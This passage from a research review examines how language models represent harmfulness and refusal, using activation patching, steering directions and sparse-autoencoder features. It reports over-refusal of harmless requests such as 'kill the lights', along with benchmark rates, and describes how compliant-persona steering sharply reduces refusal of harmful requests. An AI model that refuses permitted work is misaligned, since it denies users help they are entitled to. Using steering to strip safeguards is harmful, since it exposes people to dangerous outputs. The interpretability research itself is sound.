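|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where the activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

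Part of this result would appear in any model. The final layer's activation at the last template token determines the first token of the reply, so activations at that token have to differ in late layers between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. The early-layer grouping in Llama 3 and Qwen2 is therefore more informative than Llama 2's late grouping.

The choice of prompts could also have affected the groups. All the harmless prompts that the models refused came from XSTest, as did some of the harmless prompts they accepted. A shared style could have moved the refused prompts closer to the accepted harmless centre at the end of the instruction. But the same prompts were closer to the other centre at the last template token, so style can explain both results only if the template tokens retain much less information about style.

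### From groups to causes

Grouping activations shows what information researchers can read from them, but not whether the model uses that information. A model might represent harmfulness at the end of the instruction but base its refusals on something else, such as the word "kill". To show that an activation affects refusal, researchers have to change it and observe the reply, as Hu and colleagues did by patching.

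The two studies link refusal to different tokens, but their results may be compatible. Hu and colleagues describe the token after the harmful word as the site where the model most actively constructs its refusal, whereas Zhao and colleagues link refusal to the template tokens. In "How to make a bomb?", the token after the harmful word is the question mark at the end of the instruction. By the grouping results, its activation should mainly reflect harmfulness. Copying it into the cake run could then transfer an assessment of harm, from which the later tokens compute a refusal. The patch would cause a refusal even though the model had not yet computed one at the question mark.

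### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether these representations can change behaviour. They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean representations of harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the instruction. For comparison, they calculated a refusal direction from refused and accepted prompts at the last template token.

In practice, both directions come mostly from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The directions therefore contrast much the same prompts and differ in the token position. The label "harmfulness" is a hypothesis based on the grouping results, since the subtraction would also pick up any early sign of refusal at the end of the instruction.

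The researchers added each direction to the activations for harmless prompts, one layer at a time, and counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the prompts. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused all of them.

The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Even at its best layer, which was layer 9 in Llama 2 and around layer 13 in Qwen2, it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harmfulness affects whether these models refuse, but that a signal of harmfulness isn't always enough to cause a refusal. The direction may also have been too short. The researchers added both vectors at their original lengths, and a difference between averages can be longer at one position than at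 another. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much this matters.

The two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Two random directions in that model would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not due to chance. By comparison, activations for refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those for accepted prompts averaged −0.14.

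Two directions with low similarity could still represent the same concept. The model could represent harmfulness along one direction at the end of the instruction, then copy it into another direction at the template tokens. Both directions also make the model refuse ordinary requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful and tending to refuse it would lead to different answers.

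### Reversing the meaning of the reply

The solution was to ask the model whether a request could cause harm instead of asking it to carry the request out. For the harmless question of how to kill the lights in a room, the prompt states that a user wants to do this, then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.

Without steering, the correct answer is "No". If steering makes the model judge the request harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", a word that normally begins a helpful reply. The answer should stay "No" if steering only makes the model more likely to start with words of refusal.

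As Zhao and colleagues expected, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts changed many of Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Llama 3 showed a similar pattern with a reworded question. The researchers adapted the wording to each model because the models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

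The next table sets these results beside those for ordinary requests and compares two explanations for each direction.

| Direction added to harmless prompts | Ordinary requests | Question about harm | Explained by a changed assessment? | Explained by promoting refusing words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | More refusals | More "Certainly" | Yes | No |
| Refusal | More refusals | Mostly "No" | Not by itself | Yes |

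The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction. This vector makes a model refuse ordinary requests, but it can also make the model say "Certainly". A change in the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful explains both results. A vector that only promoted "Certainly" should make the model more willing to answer ordinary requests, and one that promoted refusing words should not produce "Certainly".

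### Could the refusal direction just promote "No"?

Steering along the refusal direction could change how likely a model is to say "No", and the experiment gives some reason to think that it does. Models already answer "No" for harmless prompts without steering, so an unchanged answer might mean only that the refusal direction has no effect on this task. But when Zhao and colleagues moved activations the opposite way along that direction, the models tended to answer "Certainly". Making the word "No" less likely could have caused that change, but making a harmless request seem even less harmful could not.

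This fits the researchers' interpretation that the refusal direction mainly represents surface signals of refusal. It also means that the task provides little evidence of a decision to decline, because "No" is a correct answer to a question here, and a model that refused to take part would more naturally say that it can't help. The refusal direction may promote several negative openings, including "No", "Sorry" and "I cannot", and the context may determine which one the model uses.

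The refusal direction might also change the model's assessment of harm. If it made a request seem more harmful but promoted "No" even more strongly, the model would still answer "No" and the changed assessment would go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues varied the question, asking about harm, wrongdoing or ethical standards, but "Certainly" always meant harmful and "No" always meant harmless. A changed assessment would be easier to detect if the model answered "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless in half the trials, and the reverse in the other half. A direction that changes the assessment should push the answer towards whichever letter means harmful, while one that only promotes refusing words should have no consistent effect.

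The researchers also applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only before the question, so that it would affect how the model processed the request but not the question. Adding the refusal direction to the same tokens in Qwen2 had almost no effect, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens, where the model computes its answer. This difference in placement may explain some of the contrast between the directions.

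Adding the refusal direction to the request did not change the model's answer, as it should have if that direction represented harmfulness in the same way as the harmfulness direction. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took directions from several token positions and added each one before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed "No" to "Certainly" most effectively in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. The placement was the same each time, so it can't explain why that direction worked best.

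These results are also relevant to an experiment in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made Gemma refuse to list the benefits of yoga by adding a refusal direction. The model warned that yoga could be dangerous, but it may have done so without judging yoga to be dangerous. Asking the steered model directly whether yoga could cause harm, preferably with neutral labels, would help test this.

### Repeating the test on newer models

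*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the reply inversion task with mixed results. Adding a harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of equal length, the harm direction changed none of Llama's replies and instead moved them towards the answer that meant safe.

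The random direction is an important control because a large enough vector can disrupt a model regardless of what the vector represents. With only two permitted answers, disruption alone could turn some "No" answers into "Certainly". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on the Qwen model. This doesn't contradict the earlier result for Llama 3, which came from another version of the model, but it makes the general claim less certain.

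There is more evidence that the two signals are separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Activations for harmful and harmless requests differed by about five standard deviations along the harmfulness direction, so the two groups barely overlapped. These figures show that the signals are distinguishable in a newer kind of model, but they don't show that either one causes the model to refuse.

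### Different harms, similar refusals

If the harmfulness direction represents an assessment of the request, it might vary with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated separate harmfulness and refusal directions for categories in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the category of hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the other categories' harmfulness directions, while the average for its refusal direction, compared with the other refusal directions, was 0.89.

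The prompts all came from one collection, so differences in style between datasets are less of a concern than in Joad and colleagues' comparison of 11 kinds of refusal. The result also resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that the effects of different harmful words become more alike just before the reply. The signal seems to lose detail about the type of harm as it approaches the reply.

The category also mattered when Zhao and colleagues used these directions to make Qwen2 judge requests involving hate, harassment or violence to be harmless. The direction from the same category changed the answer for every test prompt, while the one from political campaigning changed 32% of the answers. The direction for adult content also changed every answer, so the boundaries in the dataset may not match the distinctions the model makes. An average over all categories changed only 52%.

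This may help explain why the harmfulness direction caused fewer refusals than the refusal direction in some models. A general harmfulness direction averages assessments that partly differ, so it may represent none of them well. The refusal directions are more alike and lose less when averaged. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because steering with Llama 2's general harmfulness direction was weak even though its harmfulness directions varied less between categories than those of the other two models.

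### How much depends on the template tokens

Leong and colleagues propose that safety training leads models to rely too heavily on the template tokens. They tested this in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, first by measuring attention and then by patching.

For each attention head, researchers summed the attention from the last input token to the instruction and, separately, to the template. They then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Many heads shifted attention from the instruction to the template when the prompt was harmful. Head 21 in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a clear example.

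Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether that information affects the reply. Leong and colleagues therefore patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones and measured the change in the probability that the model would comply:

effect = P(complies, with patch) − P(complies, without patch)

By this measure, the template tokens had more influence than the instruction in all six models.

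The comparison somewhat favours the template, because the template includes the last input token, where patching the final layers has a strong effect in any model. Averaging over all layers would therefore give the template an advantage even in a model that computed its decision while processing the instruction. The attention results don't have this problem, but they are weaker evidence of causation.

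The effect of a patch also doesn't show what the activation represents, because the reply would change whether the patch altered the model's assessment of harm or its tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues cite this work to support their view that models form refusals at the template tokens, but Leong and colleagues describe the information gathered there as being about whether the request is harmful.

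Another finding by Leong and colleagues suggests that the template tokens carry at least some information about harm. They trained probes at template positions and found that, at certain layers, the probes could also recognise harmful content in the replies that a model was writing. A probe that detected only a coming refusal should do poorly at this, since a reply full of harmful content is not a refusal. So the last template token may group prompts mainly by refusal and still retain part of the assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues present their paper as proof that models can represent harm and refusal separately, but they note that models may also interleave them.

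Another reason Zhao and colleagues focused on the template was that the models refused harmful requests less reliably without these tokens. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the same effect in two models but attributed it to the unfamiliar format. A chat model has rarely if ever had to reply without its template, so the change may be weak evidence of where it normally forms a refusal.

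### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues looked for the same division in smaller units. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features, then asked whether features related to harm influence those related to refusal.

They first kept the ten features in each layer that were most similar to the refusal direction, then ranked these by attribution patching and selected the top 20. The first step was necessary because attribution patching alone often picked out irrelevant features, which in Gemma included features for creativity and programming syntax. Attribution patching scores features by their effect on the first token of the reply, and many things besides refusal can affect whether a reply starts with "I".

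The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They used the name "refusal features" for those that appeared in the results for every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, and called the rest "harm features". The refusal features were most active at the template tokens. Harm features were often active on a relevant word in the request. For example, a feature for risky behaviour was active on "overdosing".

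To test the connection, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features and measured how much the refusal features' activity fell. As a control, they suppressed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Fall after suppressing harm features | Fall after suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% |

The model also became less likely to begin its reply with "I", the usual first word of its refusals. These results are good evidence that the harm features help to activate the refusal features. But the harm features account for only about half of the refusal features' activity, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The control also had a sizeable effect in Llama, which Yeo and colleagues found more sensitive to interventions in general.

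The names of the two groups may be misleading. The researchers defined refusal features as those that appear in every category, but a feature for harm in general would too. One of Llama's refusal features has an automatic description that mentions violence and the consequences of conflict, which sounds more like harm than refusal. The experiment may therefore show that specific assessments of harm feed into a mixture of general assessments and refusal signals. That would still fit the route from specific dangers to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

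The selection method could also have missed important harm features, because every candidate had to resemble the refusal direction. The selected harm features had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 to that direction, only slightly below the refusal features' 0.23. If the harmfulness direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2, a search that starts from the refusal direction is likely to miss much of what represents harm.

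Yeo and colleagues also induced refusals of harmless requests. The selected features are almost inactive on such requests, so multiplying their activity has little effect. Instead, they set the activity to a fixed positive value, which made both models refuse many of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, although high values made Llama's text break down. They activated harm and refusal features together, so the refusals could have come from either group. Activating only the harm features would better test whether an assessment of harm can lead the model to refuse. If it can, the refusal features should become active at the template tokens without being changed directly.

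## How far patching shows where refusal is decided

Researchers have caused refusals by patching or steering just after a harmful word, at the template tokens, and in heads and neurons spread over many layers, and they have drawn different conclusions about where refusal is decided. A successful patch does not by itself establish any of these conclusions, because patching a place can cause a refusal even if that place has little to do with the decision.

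### Three accounts of the decision

Hu and colleagues argue that the decision to refuse forms in the middle layers, immediately after the harmful word. Their main evidence is that narrow patches caused refusals more often there than at the last token. Their detector for harmful requests, which reads activations at every token of the prompt, seems to support this. They compared it with a simpler detector that measures only the last token's activation along a refusal direction. When both were set to give false alarms on 10% of safe XSTest prompts, the full detector caught 98% of direct harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and the last-token detector caught 13%.

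That comparison makes the last token look less informative than it is. On XSTest, the last-token detector scored an unsafe prompt above a safe one about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full detector, so the last token contains most of the information that separates the two kinds of prompt. The large gap on other requests may come from a threshold that suited XSTest and didn't transfer.

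Leong and colleagues place the decision to refuse at the template tokens, and they suspect that safety-trained models use these tokens as a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last template token cluster mainly by whether the model refuses, which also fits this account.

The decision to refuse may also not happen in a single place. Many heads, neurons and layers may each carry enough of the signal to cause a refusal, so the model would still refuse if one of them failed.

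| Where the decision forms | A result this explains | A result this explains poorly | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the harmful word | Narrow patches there beat patches at the last token | In Llama 2, the bracket stands out, not the full stop beside the object | Harmless activations just after the word end a refusal |
| At the template tokens | Harmless activations there change replies more than those over the instruction | The last token is weaker than the token after the harmful word | A harmful patch earlier in the prompt fails if the template tokens cannot change |
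| Redundantly, in many layers | Six heads in Llama 2 can cause refusal but are not necessary | The position maps have sharp peaks | Replacing one part rarely ends a refusal, but replacing several does |

These accounts could all be partly right. The model might assess a request just after the harmful word, then use many attention heads to carry the result to the template tokens, where it is collected. Hu et al. and Leong et al. patched one region at a time, so it is hard to tell whether the accounts describe stages of one process or are alternatives.

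Patching two places at once would help show how the signal reaches the reply. In the pie run, researchers could copy the bomb activation into the token after "pie" while holding the activations of every template token except the last at their ordinary values. If the model no longer refuses, the signal was passing through those template tokens. If it still refuses, the signal can reach the last token directly from earlier in the prompt. The last token can't be held fixed too, because fixing its activations at every layer would also fix the first word of the reply.

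A related test can separate backups from stages in a chain. Suppose a model wrongly refuses "How do I kill the lights?", and let A and B be two places in the model. Researchers replace the activations at A, at B and at both with those from "How do I dim the lights?", and record how far the refusal score falls each time. They then calculate

interaction = (fall with both replaced) − (fall with A replaced) − (fall with B replaced)

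The table gives invented results for three possible models.

| Relation between A and B | A replaced | B replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions that add up | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 1 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| A passes its signal to B | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |

A refusal that needs separate signals from both A and B would also produce the result in the last row. Copying A's activation from a refused run into an answered one would tell the two cases apart. It should cause a refusal if A feeds B, but have little effect if the refusal needs both signals.

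### Redundancy in heads, layers and neurons

Some evidence for redundancy comes from patches that have almost no effect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), researchers tried to correct over-refusals in a Llama model by patching one attention head at a time. They copied the head's output at the final token of a prompt the model answered into the run on a prompt it refused. The most effective heads each corrected only 3 of 49 over-refusals (6%), and all the corrections came from late layers. The researchers infer that refusal depends on circuits distributed over many layers.

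Redundancy is one explanation for this result, but the choice of position may be another. The patches changed activations only at the final token, so a refusal signal at earlier tokens could still reach the reply. If the decision forms just after the harmful word, patching a single late head should produce few corrections whether or not the model has backups.

A correction rate of 6% may also be close to the noise level. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same fine-tuned Gemma model twice under matched settings, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance without any intervention. Other models and setups may be more stable, but a small correction rate is hard to interpret without repeated runs of the unpatched model.

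An informal 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B tested whole layers and concluded that refusal did not depend on any single one, including layer 12, whose direction had the strongest effect. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the test skipped layer 12 but still intervened on its neighbours. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the next intervention would have affected much of what layer 12 contributed. The replication gives better evidence that adding the layer 12 direction is enough to cause refusal, since doing so made the model refuse 99 of 100 everyday instructions.

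The evidence of redundancy is clearer among neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of choosing the 1% of neurons that matter most for refusal. In each of four models, neurons chosen by both methods made up only 3% to 6% of all those chosen by either, compared with about 0.5% expected from random selection. The two sets were mostly different, yet the paper reports that both could be used to install refusal.

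This result also bears on Chen and colleagues' finding that their set of safety neurons barely changed when they repeated the training. A method can select the same neurons every time even though a different set would have the same effect. If many sets are each sufficient to cause refusal, showing that one of them does so doesn't establish that refusal is decided there.

### Computing a decision or passing it on

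A patch can also succeed at a place that only relays the decision, such as the last token in the final layer. The tokens between the harmful word and the reply may be relays too, and a strong effect doesn't show whether a place computed the signal or only relayed it.

Researchers could help find the computation by copying activations from different donors, such as requests about bombs, fraud and malware, into the same pie run. The donors should have different effects where the model is still processing the details of the request, and nearly the same effect once it has reduced those details to a general assessment. The place where the effects converge would be a better candidate for the assessment than the place where patching causes the most refusals.

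Zhang and colleagues' comparison of harmful words in Qwen3.5-4B suggests that such a convergence happens somewhere between the word and the reply, but it doesn't show where. Finding the exact place would only show where the model assesses harm, and the model might still compute the refusal elsewhere.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that detecting harm and producing a refusal can happen far apart in the network. In a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, researchers added a direction for harm at layer 10. This made a refusing token about 5.5 times as probable in the prediction read from that layer. The gain faded within about two layers and had disappeared by layer 18. No combination of layers they tried in a single pass preserved the gain through to the output.

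Adding the direction again at every step of the reply recovered 65% of refusals on malicious requests and affected only 4% of benign ones. The paper concludes that the model carries out its decision to refuse over the course of the reply. But repeating the addition is a much larger intervention that changes every token the model writes, so it may not reproduce what the model normally does. The small effect on benign requests makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. A refusal score based on the first token could have missed the effect.

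### Controls for activations the model never produces

Patching copies an activation from a real run, but the resulting combination, such as "pie" at one token and information from a request about bombs at another, may be one that no prompt would produce. Doubling the output of a few heads or adding a large steering vector moves the model even further from its normal activity. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that forcing a refusal close to the output pushes late activations outside their usual range, but strengthening a signal the model already produces does not.

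Unusual activations are a particular problem in studies of refusal. A chat model that can't interpret its input may decline to answer, ask for more details or say it can't help, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when given an unfamiliar name. A patch that disrupts the model could therefore cause a refusal even if the patched activations carry no information about harm.

The most direct check is to repeat the patch with an activation from another harmless prompt. If an activation from "how to make a bomb" causes a refusal because of what it represents, an activation from "how to make a sandwich" should not have the same effect at the same layer and position. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found in one experiment that activations from harmless prompts caused refusal as often as those from harmful ones.

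Researchers should therefore report the difference between the two kinds of donor. If bomb activations cause refusals in 70% of runs and sandwich activations in 65%, the harmful content accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' check on the words "How to make a" can't replace this control, because copying identical activations doesn't disturb the model. The same objection is somewhat weaker against Arditi and Obeso's result, because their patched model wrote fluent refusals that were still about pies.

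For steering, the usual control is a random vector of the same length as the refusal direction. One random vector isn't enough, since its effect may be unusually large or small. Even many random vectors can be too easy a comparison, because most of them point in directions that the model hardly uses. The difference between the activations on two harmless prompts, scaled to the same length, would be a harder test.

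Researchers also need to check whether the model still works. In the informal Llama replication, a stronger steering vector made the model repeat "prohibited" in reply to every prompt. A program that searches for refusal phrases could easily count these replies as successful steering.

Nguyen and colleagues measured damage with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their Llama model, trained to imitate example replies, answered 35.5% of a 200-question sample correctly without steering, 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and none at 10. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so a score of zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's score hardly changed under steering, which suggests that the method's side effects depend on the model.

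A model can score well on exams even when an intervention has damaged how it handles topics closer to the intervention's subject. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods meant to make models refuse harmful requests that they previously answered. For each request, they generated ten harmless neighbours. Five kept the structure of the request but gave it an innocent purpose, and five used its harmful words in a benign context.

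The table shows results for CAST, a method that adds a refusal direction only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern.

| Model | Harmless neighbours not refused, before | After | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8% | 76.8% | −0.52 points |

Both models lost almost none of their general ability but refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. Adding the direction to every prompt did more damage, and Gemma answered only 28% of these neighbours. Canesse and colleagues identified refusals with an automated classifier, which agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.6% of a sample. Its error rate is too low to explain these changes.

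### An illusion in patching a single direction

Copying a complete activation has an advantage over changing it along a chosen direction, because the model actually produced the new value at that location. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how a patch along one direction can have a strong effect through a pathway that was inactive on both prompts.

An invented example has an MLP with two internal numbers. The first is −1 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second would promote refusal if it were positive, but it is 0 on both kinds of prompt. This MLP therefore plays no part in the model's refusals. Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

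- The harmless activation is (−1, 0) and the harmful one is (1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0).
- The part of that difference along v is (1, 1).
- Adding it to the harmless activation gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now positive, so the MLP promotes refusal. Copying the whole harmful activation would have given (1, 0), with no effect on the reply. The direction v combines the first number, which distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, with the second, which could affect refusal but never changes without patching.

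Checking the activation's length wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 1 both before and after the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch of this kind never changes an activation by more than the full difference between the two prompts. In the example, the change has a length of about 1.4, compared with 2 for the full difference.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in a small GPT-2 model that had to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in logits. Patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%. They found the same problem when they patched a subspace of 100 directions, so using more directions doesn't necessarily avoid it.

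Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. How much that answers the objection depends on the experiment's purpose. A researcher who wants to control refusal can use an inactive pathway that works when patched. But the effect is misleading as evidence of where refusal normally arises, because the model doesn't use that pathway on either prompt.

Comparing the result with a whole-activation patch at the same place is a useful but inconclusive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the corresponding whole-activation patch. An activation can contain opposing signals, so one part of it may have a larger effect than the whole. A direction is most suspicious when it has a strong effect at a place where the whole patch does almost nothing.

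Refusal directions calculated by difference in means are less prone to this illusion. In the example, the difference in means is (2, 0), and adding it has no effect, as it should. A direction found by searching for the largest effect on refusal is riskier, because the search can favour an inactive pathway. Applying a vector at layers or positions other than the one it came from also increases the risk. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions test "representational relevance" and were not meant to establish that the directions mediate refusal in normal use.

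### The effect of training

Even a well-controlled patching result may apply only to models with similar training. Nguyen and colleagues patched versions of the same base models that had been trained in different ways. Some were trained on example replies, with or without written reasoning, and others on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called ORPO.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head in layer 30 had the strongest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training on written reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 dominated and promoted refusal, with a normalised effect of 0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, many components had similar effects after plain imitation and ORPO, but the effects were less even after training on reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs mattered most after every training method.

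The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needed a different selection of training examples. Some of the rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the rankings of Gemma's components correlated at 0.93 after reasoning-based training but only 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. We would expect this if many components contribute about equally, so the top component in such a model may have no special role.

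Earlier training can matter too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on two simple copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. When the tasks were balanced during pretraining, restoring a single attention input in the second layer recovered both tasks. With unbalanced pretraining, one task depended more on that input and the other on an MLP. The circuitry that patching revealed after refusal training also depended on the pretraining. The tasks have little in common with requests to a chatbot, but the results show that the same refusal training can build on different components.

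The effect also varies by model family. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions to prompts the models would otherwise accept had the largest effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma. A weak result in Gemma could therefore be due to the model as much as to the direction.

### The persona a model adopts

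In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona made them refuse harmful requests much less often. To find where this steering had its effect, they removed the persona's direction from the activations at different layers and counted how often refusal returned.

Llama refused 97.4% of the requests normally and 1.6% with the persona. Removing the direction at the layer where the researchers had added it restored refusal to 96.8%, but this mostly just undid the addition. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, and restored refusal to 85.9%. Removing it four layers after the addition restored refusal to only 49.8%, which suggests that the persona had already affected the reply by then.

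As a control, Zhong and Li removed a random direction at the layer that gave 85.9%, and the refusal rate stayed at 1.6%. This is a weak control because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of an activation's length, and removing it changes the activation very little. A fairer control would move the activation as far as removing the persona does.

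The persona steering also damaged the Llama model, making 56% of its replies incoherent or otherwise unusable. Some refusals may therefore have returned only because the model was working properly again. Qwen's results were similar but less extreme. Its refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9% under the persona steering, then rose to 75.7% when the researchers removed the persona direction two layers later.

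Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona prevents the model from expressing it. They report that adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not restore refusal, while adding it at late layers partly did. Late additions are more likely to work in any model because fewer layers remain to counteract them, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the persona acts after the model computes the signal. If they are right, patching an early activation shows what the rest of the model does with it under one persona, and the same patch might fail under another.

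### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the response can still change along the way. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written reasoning in one such model carries part of the refusal, which makes steering less effective.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML 2026) identifies three directions in GPT-OSS-120B. One represents the harmfulness of the prompt before the model starts to reason. Another represents whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together. Strengthening this second direction led to self-doubt and repetitive loops. The third is a standard refusal direction.

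The refusal direction separated the activations best of the three, but the paper calls it "causally brittle". Steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly instead of clearly refusing. A direction can therefore predict refusal very well but be a poor way to cause it. In reasoning models, the template tokens also come before the reasoning, so patching them may influence the reasoning before the model has decided whether to refuse.

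### The shortage of experiments on frontier models

Almost all the patching experiments on refusal used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which were far from the most capable models of their time. Frank swapped attention heads in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but found evidence of a gate only in the small ones. Arditi and colleagues induced refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters by adding a vector (steering), which gives less evidence than patching about where refusal is decided. The study of refusals in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, also used steering.

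The main obstacle is that patching requires a model's internal activations, and the companies that develop the leading models generally don't release the weights needed to compute them. Anthropic's researchers could examine refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model was their own, but they traced features instead of copying activations between prompts, and Haiku was one of the company's smaller models.

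Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Frank found that weakening a single head had less effect in the larger model of every pair, so a method that looks for one decisive component may fail more often as models grow. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and left larger ones as an open question. Hu and colleagues don't know whether the layers they chose for their detector would suit models with 70 billion parameters or more.

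## What the experiments say about over-refusal

Zhao and colleagues give two examples of over-refusals that Llama-3-Instruct-8B made without any patching. It declined to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about trading, and to describe the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. Few researchers have patched prompts like these, so patching has so far helped them design tests more than it has helped them explain natural over-refusals.

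### Benchmarks and recent rates

XSTest contains harmless prompts built around words such as "kill" and "strangle". It also includes unsafe prompts for contrast, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, with a hard set of 1,319 harmless ones called Hard-1K and 655 harmful ones for comparison. PHTest uses automatically generated prompts.

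Developers report very low over-refusal rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) gives 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4, with margins of error about as large as the rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, quotes 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

The summaries for Anthropic's 2026 models compare over-refusal in words. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 wrongly refused cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused malicious requests much more reliably. In July, it described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. In September, it wrote that Mythos 5.1 continued to help with harmless security tasks.

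Independent tests with harder prompts produced very different refusal rates. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of Hard-1K. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 13% of a subset of Hard-1K made up of prompts that most of their eight models refuse. A rate of 0.23% on one collection can't be compared with 88.6% on another, because both the prompts and the models differ. Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should control their vocabulary, since the refusal rate depends on which words the prompts contain.

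Some refusals that users see may come from a separate filter rather than from the chat model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes complaints that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions. One user received a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message and were "intentionally broad right now". If a filter produces such notices, patching the chat model can't explain them.

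### Two explanations of refusing to "kill the lights"

A model may refuse "How do I kill the lights?" because it interprets "kill" as hurting something and classifies the request as harmful. Or it may correctly interpret the request as turning off the lights and classify it as harmless, but still refuse because training linked the word "kill" to refusal.

The models seem to misread some harmless requests and to understand others but refuse them anyway. Llama-2-7b-chat has refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room, saying that it can't help harm any living thing, including lights, which sounds like a misreading. But when Llama 3 refused the question about severing employment, it suggested talking to a career counsellor, so it had evidently understood that the user wanted to leave a job.

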